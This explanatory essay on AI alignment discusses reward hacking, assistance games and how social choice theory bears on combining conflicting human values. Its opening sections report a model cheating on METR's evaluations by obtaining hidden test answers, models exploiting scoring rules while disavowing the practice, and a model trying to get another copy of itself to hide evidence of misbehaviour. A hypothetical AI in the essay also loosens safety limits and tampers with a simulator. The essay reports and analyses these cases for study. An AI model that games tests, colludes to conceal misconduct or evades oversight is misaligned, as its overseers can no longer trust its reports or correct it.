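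In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. With METR's standard set-up, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested. In some tasks, it obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers that it was not supposed to have.

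METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. When METR counted it as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. When METR excluded the attempts with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. The longer estimates would be unreliable even without cheating, because only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder reported.

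Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's usual count, and more than 20 times better on the most generous count. Before METR could report how capable Sol was, it had to decide whether a task counted as completed when the model had broken the rules.

METR cautions that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI also acknowledges some cheating in its own documentation, as Buntz (2026) noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

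More than one model behaves this way. In *ImpossibleBench*, first released in 2025, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave coding models tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by violating the instructions, and several leading models often passed.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR added that if a future model appeared to cheat much less, it might only have learned to hide its cheating. The ministries face the same uncertainty with their malaria surveys, as does anyone who rewards a system for passing inspections.

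### Understanding a goal and adopting it

In the Greek legend, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and starves because this includes his food. A modern language model would see the problem with this wish. People might therefore avoid formulas and tell a model what they want in ordinary language. Heylighen thinks that language models absorb human values along with knowledge, because they learn both from human writing. He thinks the main challenge is making sure that they apply those values intelligently, for example by recognizing without being told that closing clinics is a bad way to end malaria.

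This approach works well against misunderstandings of the goal, but a system may understand what people want and still pursue something else. For example, a call-centre worker whose pay depends on the number of calls may know that customers want help and still hang up on the difficult ones.

There is evidence that some models fail in this second way. In 2025 METR reported that recent models had exploited its scoring rules, yet disavowed such tricks when asked and seemed to know that users did not want them. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A model that had merely misread its instructions would have had no reason to conceal anything. These cases are hard to reconcile with Heylighen's claim that language models take their goals from users' prompts, since METR did not ask for cheating and in some tasks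 forbade it.

The two failures need different fixes. A clearer request is the obvious fix for a misunderstanding. It may also reduce cheating, but if training has rewarded a model for high scores however it got them, developers need to change what they reward. The ministries could find out which failure they face by asking the model beforehand which malaria plans they would accept. If it says they would reject closing clinics, then closes clinics a month later, better wording is unlikely to be enough.

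Even a model that can understand and adopt people's intentions has nothing to adopt if they have no settled intention. The ministries may never have considered how much maternity care they would give up to prevent a thousand infections, or may disagree about it.

### Written constitutions

Some developers train a model to follow a constitution, a document of general principles such as honesty and avoiding harm. These principles can cover cases that a request doesn't mention. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, doubt that a constitution would make a sufficiently capable system safe if developers turned its principles into a fixed score for outcomes.

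Marklund and colleagues imagine an electricity company that has an AI maintain its software. The AI scores well if there are few power cuts and the software passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so the software still passes. The risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The company could forbid both tricks once it had thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are far too many possible tricks to find and forbid in advance.

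They put a lower bound on the information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ K / p

K grows with the amount of information needed to identify one safe outcome. Each outcome has some probability of being achieved by a capable system, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be, and p is the highest of these probabilities. If p is low, any one safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the objective has to identify a great many alternatives. In the example of a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes of data, and the objective might have to identify millions or billions of outcomes.

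The basic calculation assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. People generalise much better. Anyone who knows that poisoning one village's well is wrong also knows that poisoning the next village's well is wrong. In a second version, Marklund and colleagues sort outcomes into groups and let the system generalise perfectly within each group. They still get a huge number, but only by assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

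That is hard to believe of a broad group of outcomes, such as all those in which malaria is gone and nobody is worse off. A capable system could probably achieve at least one of them, so p for the whole group might be close to 1, and much less information would be required. The proof is a good reason not to rely on a list of forbidden tricks, but a weaker reason not to rely on broad principles that a model can generalise. Marklund and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to models that have finished training and no longer explicitly maximise a score.

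### Uncertainty about the objective

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes that machines should treat every objective as uncertain. In an *assistance game*, the system tries to give people what they want without knowing exactly what that is. It treats their instructions, choices and corrections as evidence.

Suppose the system is considering whether to drain a marsh where mosquitoes breed. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that this would be worth 10 to the people nearby and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth −20. Draining at once has an expected value of −2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the system asks first and people approve the plan only if it is good for them, the expected value is 6. So the system has a reason to ask, and the same reason to let people switch it off. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018)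 groups research on this "off-switch game" with other efforts to make AI systems value correction as people do, or at least not mind it.

The incentive to ask may disappear when the system is confident and people are unreliable. If the system is 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting at once has an expected value of 8.5. Asking first has an expected value of 9.5 if people always answer correctly, but 7.4 if they are wrong one time in five. In the second case, by its own estimate, the system would do better to act without asking.

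The system also needs an accurate model of why people behave as they do. If it treated spending on medical care as evidence of how much care people needed, it would repeat the hospital software's error and estimate that Black patients needed less help. More spending data would increase its confidence in that estimate.

### Stopping early and asking for approval

People can also limit how hard a system pursues its objective. If the clinic's AI stops when four nurses remain for childbirth, it achieves the best possible result even though its objective leaves out childbirth. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information people can provide, some objective optimised to some limited degree improves on the starting point. Developers already apply such limits when they stop training early or keep a model's behaviour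 close to that of an earlier version.

The proof does not establish where the limit should be. The clinic's objective rises steadily from 1.39 towards 3.58, with nothing to identify 2.77 as the place to stop. A limit that keeps a system close to familiar methods also makes it less likely to discover an unfamiliar vaccine.

With staged approval, people look at the results after each stage and decide whether to continue, change the objective or stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can guarantee an improvement at each stage if people keep choosing the attributes where a little more would do the most good. At the start, extra nursing time adds to the clinic's welfare at a rate of 0.5 per nurse in either malaria task and 0.125 in childbirth, so the objective should contain the malaria tasks. Once each task has four nurses, the rate is 0.25 for all three, and the clinic should stop moving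 nurses.

The guarantee requires the system to change things slowly enough for people to react, and to leave them free to change its objective or switch it off. The system must also be efficient, meaning it never damages one attribute without using the freed resources for another. Without the efficiency condition, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the system off at once.

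People also have to notice what is getting worse. An annual review of a malaria programme would catch an empty maternity ward, but it might miss drug resistance that takes ten years to develop. The review would also come too late to prevent irreversible damage in the first year.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer another solution, in which the system keeps every attribute its objective omits at its current level. Any gain in the objective then increases welfare, and with regular updates to the objective, the system eventually reaches the best possible state. But to keep the omitted attributes steady, the system must know what they are. Many were omitted because people could not list them, so this approach partly assumes a solution to the original problem.

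### What reward engineers could do

Socher wants the reward engineers mentioned in section 1 to look for bad solutions before a system finds them. He imagines a company that tells an AI to maximise customer satisfaction scores at its call centre. The AI might have a million bots fill in the survey with top marks, or give customers $10,000 for every failed order. He thinks reward engineers would need to understand AI and the industry concerned, and have some training in philosophy.

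Marklund and colleagues' electricity example suggests that even very good reward engineers would miss some of the tricks open to an extremely capable system. With simpler systems, careful work on the indicator can achieve a lot. Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the maker of the hospital software, which confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the company then tried replacing predicted cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

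They could find the fault because the hospital's medical records contained evidence of need separate from the costs the software predicted. A reward engineer working on malaria should ask for similar separate evidence, such as a second blood survey that doesn't affect the system's score. If the first survey showed infections falling and the second did not, the ministries would know that the system had learned to improve the score without improving anyone's health.

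## What value judgements does "solved" contain?

Even a malaria system that never exploits a survey and always does what the ministries mean would need value judgements, such as whether a death at 80 counts as much as a death at five. Blood tests cannot settle that question, and if nobody answers it, the system will still act on some answer when it chooses between two plans. Work on inequality, climate change or disease also requires numbers that express such judgements, and changing one that looks like a technical detail can reverse what an obedient system would do.

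### Inequality

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), the tax project that Socher worked on, makes its value judgements unusually easy to see because its objective is a short formula. It simulates a small grid world in which AI workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The workers differ in building skill, and each wants more coins for less work. An AI planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and the planner learn by trial and error, each adapting to the other. Some high earners learned to move income from one tax year to another to pay less tax.

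In the planner's objective, equality times productivity, productivity is the total of everyone's income. Equality comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, with an adjustment for the number of people, N:

equality = 1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini

The result is 1 when everyone has the same income and 0 when one person has everything. Here are three invented economies of four people:

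| Incomes | Total | Equality | Equality × total | Poorest person's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 15, 15 | 60 | 1.00 | 60.0 | 15 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100 | 0.67 | 66.7 | 10 |
| 100, 20, 12, 8 | 140 | 0.32 | 45.3 | 8 |

A planner that maximises the product would choose the second economy. One that maximises total income would choose the third, and one that considers only the poorest person would choose the first. All three planners could be equally clever and have the same information.

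Multiplying equality by productivity contains a surprisingly extreme value judgement, because it gives the richest person's income no weight. With four people, the score equals the sum of the poorest person's income times 2, the next person's times 4/3, the next person's times 2/3 and the richest person's times 0. In the third economy, destroying 80 of the richest person's 100 coins would leave the score at 45.3. Some egalitarians would accept that, especially if they worry about how very rich people use political power. But many people who would endorse "equality times productivity" as an even-handed compromise would be surprised by it. The product also leaves out labour, so the planner gains nothing by letting exhausted workers rest.

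By the planner's own measure, its taxes scored 16 per cent higher in 2020 than the Saez tax, which follows a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. A revised paper, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), reported gains of 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten. Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on a second objective, which adds up the workers' wellbeing (a value for coins minus a penalty for labour) and gives more weight to workers with fewer coins. On that objective, the gains were 8 per cent with four workers and 2 per cent with ten.

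The choice of objective also affected which of the older tax systems looked better. The Saez tax always beat a simplified version of the American federal income tax on the wellbeing objective, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. The choice of measure mattered again when the team tested its taxes on people who played the game online for money. The AI's taxes did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity and better on a measure of welfare that favours people with low incomes. Whether the AI had improved on the Saez tax therefore depended on which of these two reasonable measures one preferred.

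Zheng and colleagues warn that their results are not ready for real policy. Later projects have used language models as the planner. *LLM Economist* (2025) reports social welfare similar to that under the best Saez taxes, while *TaxAgent* (2025) claims to beat the Saez tax by raising equality "without substantially compromising productivity". That claim depends on how much lost output counts as substantial, which voters disagree about.

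### Damage a century away

What counts as solving climate change depends heavily on the discount rate, which converts future costs into present ones. Suppose a sea wall would cost $50 billion today and prevent $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. At a discount rate of 1.4 per cent a year, that damage is worth about $249 billion today, so the wall is well worth building. At 4.3 per cent, it is worth about $15 billion, so the wall costs far more than it saves. Two AI systems could make the same predictions about flooding and construction but reach opposite conclusions about whether to build the wall because they use different discount rates.

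The two rates come from a real dispute. The economist Nicholas Stern led a review for the British government in 2006 that used the lower rate and called for rapid cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, criticised it within weeks, in *The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), and favoured a higher rate and slower cuts. Goulder and Williams (2012), in *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation*, break both rates into parts:

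discount rate ≈ ρ + η × g

g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Together they justify some discounting even if everyone counts equally, because a dollar does less for a richer descendant than for a poorer ancestor. The other part of the discount rate, ρ, discounts people's welfare simply because they live later.

In Goulder and Williams' comparison, growth is 1.3 per cent and η is 1 on both sides. The whole gap comes from ρ, which is 0.1 per cent for Stern and 3 per cent for Nordhaus. With Stern's number, a person's welfare 100 years from now counts about 90 per cent as much as the same welfare today. With Nordhaus's, it counts about 5 per cent as much. When Nordhaus put Stern's values into his own model, the best carbon price for 2015 rose from $35 to $360 a ton. (The exact rates vary with the source. The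 Cato Institute's *How Should We Value Future* gives Nordhaus's as 5.5 per cent, which would make the trillion dollars worth less than $5 billion.)

Nordhaus discounted the future because money earns a return, not because he was indifferent to the unborn. If investments grow by 4.3 per cent a year, the $50 billion for the sea wall would become about $3.4 trillion in a century, and future people might well prefer the money to the wall. But somebody would have to invest it and leave it alone for 100 years. Goulder and Williams think the two sides are partly answering different questions, namely whether a policy raises social welfare and whether its winners could compensate its losers. A market return is the right rate for the second question, but the possibility of compensation does little for the losers if nobody pays them.

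The philosopher Kelleher reads Nordhaus as describing the path countries would choose, given what they currently want, if they could coordinate. That is a respectable aim for someone advising today's governments, but people born in 2100 have no influence on what those governments want. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, complain that Stern ignored a moral tradition, going back to David Hume, that allows people to care more about those close to them. They think most of the public would agree with that tradition, and most parents certainly would. But an AI system that works for the whole world has no family to favour, and it is not obvious whose attachments it should adopt.

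Experts are less divided than this history suggests. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues surveyed 197 economists and 29 philosophers for *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*. Of those who gave a range, 77 per cent of the economists and all but one of the philosophers would accept 2 per cent. At that rate, the trillion dollars is worth about $138 billion. Only about half the philosophers gave any numbers, so their near-unanimity rests on a dozen or so people. The two groups also had different reasons. The median philosopher wanted no discount for time itself, while the median economist wanted 0.5 per cent. Many of the philosophers also disliked the whole framework.

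People who agree on a discount rate for different reasons can disagree when growth changes. One person might reach 2 per cent with ρ = 0, η = 2 and growth of 1 per cent, and another with ρ = 1 per cent, η = 1 and the same growth. If climate change then stopped growth, the first person's rate would fall to zero and the second's to 1 per cent. The first would value the trillion dollars at $1 trillion, and the second at $370 billion.

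New governments change these numbers. Under American guidance from 2003, agencies should use discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent and count only domestic effects, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric*. At 7 per cent, the trillion dollars is worth about $1.2 billion. New guidance in 2023 specified 2 per cent, but President Trump brought back the 2003 version, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports. The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) states that the government no longer maintains a uniform estimate of the harm from greenhouse gases. An agency that asked an AI for the best climate policy in 2024 and again in 2026 might get opposite answers even if the science had not changed.

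### Who would set the temperature

Solar geoengineering might make it possible to choose the world's temperature. In the best-known version, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did much the same and cooled the planet by about half a degree. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) cites estimates of a few billion dollars a year for an early programme and $10 billion to $20 billion a year at full scale, which many countries could afford on their own.

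Cutting emissions suffers from free riders, who leave the work to others. Cheap geoengineering has what economists call a free driver. Suppose one country wants no cooling, another wants half a degree and a third wants one and a half degrees, and any of them can pay for the spraying. The first two have no easy way to warm the planet again, so everyone gets one and a half degrees of cooling. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) lists India, Brazil and Indonesia among the many countries that would prefer less solar heating. Hartzmark and Shue doubt that sanctions would deter a government that faced millions of deaths from heat or flooding.

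Solar geoengineering that brings temperatures back to normal may change rainfall, so someone has to decide how to weigh one against the other. An AI could help a great deal with the engineering, and it might forecast the effect on each region's rainfall better than anyone can now, but those forecasts would not determine the right temperature. *Conducting more inclusive solar geoengineering research* (2021) looks back at a study of 12 climate models that used a weight between 0 and 1 to balance temperature against rainfall. Other writers later cited the same research to claim that moderate geoengineering would benefit everyone, that it would create winners and losers, or a mixture of the two.

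People alive now would also be deciding for their descendants. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so if a later generation stopped spraying, the hidden warming would return abruptly. Hartzmark and Shue assume a 0.5 per cent chance of this each year, or about 39 per cent over a century. They still find that geoengineering raises welfare under their main assumptions, and they question proposals to prohibit it, such as one from a United Nations advisory committee. Their calculation treats the world as one economy, so large enough gains in hot countries can make up for losses elsewhere, a trade that a farmer who lost the monsoon might not accept.

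### Health

Health agencies compare diseases with the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one lost year of healthy life. It has two parts:

DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × its disability weight)

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. Suppose one disease causes 3,000 DALYs a year by killing 100 people who would each have lived another 30 years. Another kills nobody but leaves 20,000 people in pain all year. If the pain has a weight of 0.1, the second disease causes 2,000 DALYs and ranks below the first, but if the weight is 0.2, it causes 4,000 and ranks above it.

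For the first Global Burden of Disease study, which covered 1990, experts settled the disability weights by discussion. For the 2010 edition, researchers asked the public. According to *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year*, 14,710 people in five countries and another 16,328 online read short descriptions of two people's health and picked the healthier one. Their answers ranked the conditions but didn't show how bad each was compared with death. So the researchers also asked some people to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness, and used those answers to place the ranking on the scale from 0 to 1.

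People in different countries rank conditions in much the same order but give them different weights. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* repeated the exercise with 37,318 people in Japan. Their weights correlated strongly with the global ones, but for 55 of 226 conditions the two differed by more than a factor of two, which is enough to reverse the ranking in the example above. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, surveyed a poor part of Cape Town because they doubted that the global weights represented such communities, where someone with an injured leg may have to walk to a tap for water.

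Disability scholars question both the accuracy of the weights and the assumption that disability is bad in itself. Most people who answer the surveys have never had the condition they are judging. In a 1999 study of what they called the disability paradox, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger found that more than half of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed rated their quality of life as good or excellent. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in *The Minority Body* (2016) that many disabilities are differences that are not bad in themselves, and that much of the harm comes from how other people treat disabled people. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* counts autism as a loss of health, which many autistic people reject. If Barnes is right, a system that minimises DALYs would spend money on finding cures when the same money would do more good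 if spent on ramps, interpreters and training for employers.

The arithmetic is harsher when lives are at stake. A treatment that gives ten more years to someone with no disability saves ten DALYs. If the patient has a lasting condition with a disability weight of 0.3, those years include three DALYs of disability, so the treatment saves only seven. With one dose left, the system would give it to the first patient. In 1992 the United States government rejected Oregon's plan to ration treatment for poor patients, partly because the rankings behind it seemed to value disabled people's lives less.

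Supporters of the measure reply that the weights measure health, not anyone's worth. That fairly describes the survey, but it doesn't defend making DALYs the objective. Their better reply is that abolishing the weights would set them all to zero, so hearing aids and pain relief would count for nothing because they save no lives. A more promising repair is to count every saved year of life in full and use the weights only to compare treatments that don't save lives, though this still requires deciding how many hearing aids are worth one life.

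Ageing raises the question of what counts as a disease. It causes most deaths in rich countries, and some researchers want regulators to classify it as a disease so that companies can test drugs against it. The philosopher Christopher Boorse's influential definition of disease, a departure from what is normal for a person's age and sex, would exclude normal ageing. The World Health Organization planned to include "old age" in its latest classification of diseases, but changed the wording after critics called it ageist.

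The label affects an AI system's priorities less than the lifespan the system treats as normal. Statisticians calculate lost years by comparing each death with a standard lifespan, which was 86 years at birth in the 2010 study. With a simpler standard of 90, a child who dies of malaria at five loses 85 years and a person who dies at 80 loses ten, so the child's death counts as much as eight and a half deaths at 80. With a standard of 150, the lifespan Amodei hopes for, the losses would be 145 and 70 years, and the child's death would count as much as about two deaths at 80. A system using the second standard would move a good deal of money from malaria nets to research on ageing, even without an instruction to give children less weight.

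### Whose interests count

All these formulas add up something for everyone, so somebody has to decide who counts as "everyone". The American guidance on domestic effects leaves out foreigners. A high ρ includes future people but gives their welfare less weight. In *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024), welfare depends entirely on human consumption, so a species' extinction matters only if people lose something by it. The damage studies the paper draws on mostly leave out biodiversity. To cover everything those studies miss, Barrage and Nordhaus add half a per cent of world output at three degrees of warming, which they call a judgmental adjustment.

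Including animals can reverse a decision. Suppose a system must cut farm emissions without reducing the supply of meat. Beef causes several times the emissions of chicken, so the system would replace cattle with chickens. A beef animal yields roughly 250 kilograms of meat and a chicken about two, so it takes about 125 chickens to replace one beef animal. If the difference in emissions is 40 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilogram of meat, which is within the range of published estimates, replacing that animal avoids ten tonnes. At $200 a tonne, close to the figure implied by the median views in Nesje and colleagues' survey, this is worth $2,000.

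That comes to $16 per chicken. If sparing a chicken six weeks in a crowded shed is worth more than $16, the policy does more harm than good, leaving aside the welfare of the cattle. If chickens don't count, the policy is clearly worthwhile for its climate benefit. Better climate science would not help the system choose between these answers, and research on what chickens feel would help only after someone had decided that those feelings matter. Cheap laboratory-grown meat would make the choice unnecessary, which is a good reason to ask for that instead.

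AI systems may eventually belong on the list too. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future. If each of ten million copies of a system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering as much as a person, together they would matter as much, on average, as 10,000 people. Ignoring them could be a serious wrong. But copies are cheap, and under any objective that adds up welfare, counting them would let a company change the right answer by running more of them.

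### Agreement on aims, disagreement on prices

Surveys regularly find that people around the world want the same things. Andre, Boneva and colleagues interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*. They found that 69 per cent were willing to give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, and 89 per cent wanted more political action. The countries surveyed have 92 per cent of the world's population, according to IZA's *Global Climate Change Survey*, so this is about as close to a global opinion as anyone has measured. People also tended to underestimate how many of their fellow citizens would contribute.

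People who tell an interviewer they would contribute may not actually pay, a concern that Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated* put to the researchers. Even if they all did pay, the money might not be enough. One per cent of world output is roughly $1 trillion a year, the bottom of the $1 trillion to $4 trillion range that Hartzmark and Shue cite for the cost of dealing with climate change. The survey does not establish who should pay any remaining cost.

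People are choosier when researchers ask about particular policies. *Fighting Climate Change* (2025), by Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Adrien Fabre and colleagues, surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries. Support for a policy depended heavily on whether people thought it would reduce emissions, whether it would hurt poor households, and whether their own household would lose money. The first question is factual, and a good forecasting system might settle it. The other two are about who bears the cost, and a more accurate forecast could worsen disagreement by showing people exactly how much they stand to lose.

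*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in 40 million decisions by website visitors, who chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In most places people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The visitors were volunteers, so they don't represent their countries as Andre and colleagues' samples do. But Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?* reports that age, education, income and politics made little difference to their answers, while geography made more. Countries fell into western, eastern and southern clusters, and the preference for the young was noticeably weaker in the eastern one. A health objective that uses a standard lifespan sets how much a young life counts relative to an old one, and any single weighting for the whole world would fit some of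 these countries better than others.

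## Can conflicting values be combined into one goal?

If countries weigh young and old lives differently, a system that serves all of them needs some way to combine their views. Voting is the obvious method, and it works well with two options. With three or more, it can fail to produce a consistent group ranking, even if every voter is consistent and honest.

### A majority against everything

Suppose the world consists of three equal blocs with one very capable AI, which can give priority to only one problem. The blocs rank the candidates like this:

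| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Health | Climate | Growth |
| 2 | Climate | Growth | Health |
| 3 | Growth | Health | Climate |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer health to climate, blocs 1 and 2 prefer climate to growth, and blocs 2 and 3 prefer growth to health, so every option loses to another by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

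An AI told to do what the majority wants could not do so if majority preferences formed a cycle. Suppose two thirds of the world prefer that it work on growth rather than health, two thirds prefer climate to growth, and two thirds prefer health to climate. An AI that started with health and followed each majority would switch to growth, then to climate, then back to health, having spent money on projects it left unfinished. If it refused to switch, it would defy two thirds of the world whichever problem it had chosen. A more capable AI would do no better, because no option has majority support over both of the others.

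The blocs could instead hold two votes, with the loser of the first dropping out. If the first vote is health against climate, health wins and then loses to growth. If it is climate against growth, climate wins and then loses to health. If it is growth against health, growth wins and then loses to climate. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so the official who sets the order chooses the world's priority, even though the role looks neutral. An AI that took the options in alphabetical order would put climate against growth first and end up working on health.

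Cycles are unusual. If every ranking of three options were equally likely, a large electorate would produce a cycle about 9 per cent of the time, and real voters tend to agree more than this assumes. But the risk rises with the number of options, and a superintelligence could offer a great many.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. Its most famous result comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 looked for a rule that would turn everyone's rankings into one ranking for the group. He wanted it to meet five conditions:

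- **Any opinions allowed:** the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- **A proper ranking:** the result covers every option and never goes round in a circle.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- **Independence:** the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- **No dictator:** there is nobody whose preferences the group follows whatever the others want.

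Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for a finite group of people meets all five. Majority voting fails to give a proper ranking, as the blocs show. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking, fails independence. Health, climate and growth all tie if a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. If growth drops out, health beats climate by two to one. Removing growth changes the result between health and climate, although nobody has changed how they rank those two.

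Some groups can still combine their preferences despite Arrow's theorem. Majority voting meets all the theorem's conditions when there are only two options, and many groups have preferences that don't produce a cycle. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use more information than rankings. Groups willing to give up the independence condition can choose from many workable voting methods, though these can produce different results.

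*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three respectable voting methods produce different winners from the same 23 votes. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Majorities also prefer B to C and C to A, which makes a cycle. Ranked pairs breaks it by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's over B, and so puts B first.

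Dishonest voting is another problem. Suppose the three blocs vote on health against climate first, then on the winner against growth. If everyone votes honestly, growth wins, which is bloc 1's last choice. But if bloc 1 votes for climate in the first round, climate wins both rounds, and bloc 1 gets its second choice. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that opportunities like this exist under every rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, unless one voter always decides the outcome or only two options can ever win.

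Their theorem doesn't show that people will lie, or that they will know enough about other voters to do it successfully. Voters' ignorance has probably limited strategic voting in many real elections, but it may do so less when every voter has an AI that can work out which lie would help. A rule that picks one voter at random and adopts their first choice gives nobody a reason to lie, though it gives a bloc with 1 per cent of the votes a 1 per cent chance of deciding for everyone.

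Amartya Sen found in 1970 that personal freedom adds another difficulty to combining values. Suppose an AI has made one dose of a drug that slows ageing, and Anna may take it, Ben may take it, or nobody may. Anna disapproves of such drugs and would most like nobody to take it, but she would rather take it herself than have Ben gloat about his longer life. Ben would most like Anna to take it, because he thinks that would end her disapproval. His second choice is to take it himself, and his last is for nobody to take it, because the dose would be wasted.

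If Ben isn't taking the drug, whether Anna takes it seems to be her own business, and she would refuse. If Anna isn't taking it, whether Ben does is his business, and he would accept. So Ben gets the dose. Yet both would prefer Anna to have it instead, and a system that followed their unanimous preference would give Anna a drug she has the right to refuse.

Sen proved that no rule can accept all possible preferences, give at least two people the final say over one private matter each, follow every unanimous preference and still avoid ranking options in a cycle. This doesn't make personal rights incoherent, because the conflict comes from people's preferences about each other's lives, and an AI could decline to count those. But somebody would have to decide which preferences those are. That is fairly easy for a preference about a neighbour's diet and much harder for one about a neighbour's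 refusal of a vaccine, which can affect one's own health.

### Ways out, and what they cost

Rankings leave out how much people care. Suppose an AI could measure how much each bloc would gain from each option, compared with having no agreement at all:

| Priority | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 90 | 1 |
| Climate | 8 | 7 | 2 | 17 | 112 | 2 |
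| Growth | 3 | 3 | 10 | 16 | 90 | 3 |

The blocs rank the options as before, but the cycle no longer prevents a decision. Health comes first when the gains are added, climate when they are multiplied, and growth when only the smallest gain counts.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding, in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles are consistent in the standard sense of expected utility theory, and that society's preferences are too. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. From these assumptions he proved that the value of an outcome for society must be a weighted sum of its values for individuals:

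social value = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility and a₁ is its weight. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, which can decide the outcome. If bloc 2's numbers should all be doubled, climate wins with 24, against 21 for health and 19 for growth. Bloc 2's behavior can't show whether they should be, because doubling them leaves its choices unchanged, even between gambles. To set the weights, somebody must compare one person's gain with another's. People often do this, for instance when they give up a seat on a bus, but a comparison between a billion people who fear floods and a billion who fear cancer would be far less reliable.

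Multiplying avoids that comparison. In 1950 John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the outcome with the largest product of gains over what each would have without a deal. He also allowed lotteries between options, which the table leaves out. Doubling bloc 2's numbers doubles all three products, so climate still wins. But the result depends on bargaining power. If bloc 3 could secure a gain of 1 on its own, its gains from a deal would fall to 8, 1 and 9, and the products would become 80 for health, 56 for climate and 81 for growth. Bloc 3 would get its first choice because it would lose less if there were no deal. This may accurately predict what the blocs would sign, but it gives little reason to think the result fair.

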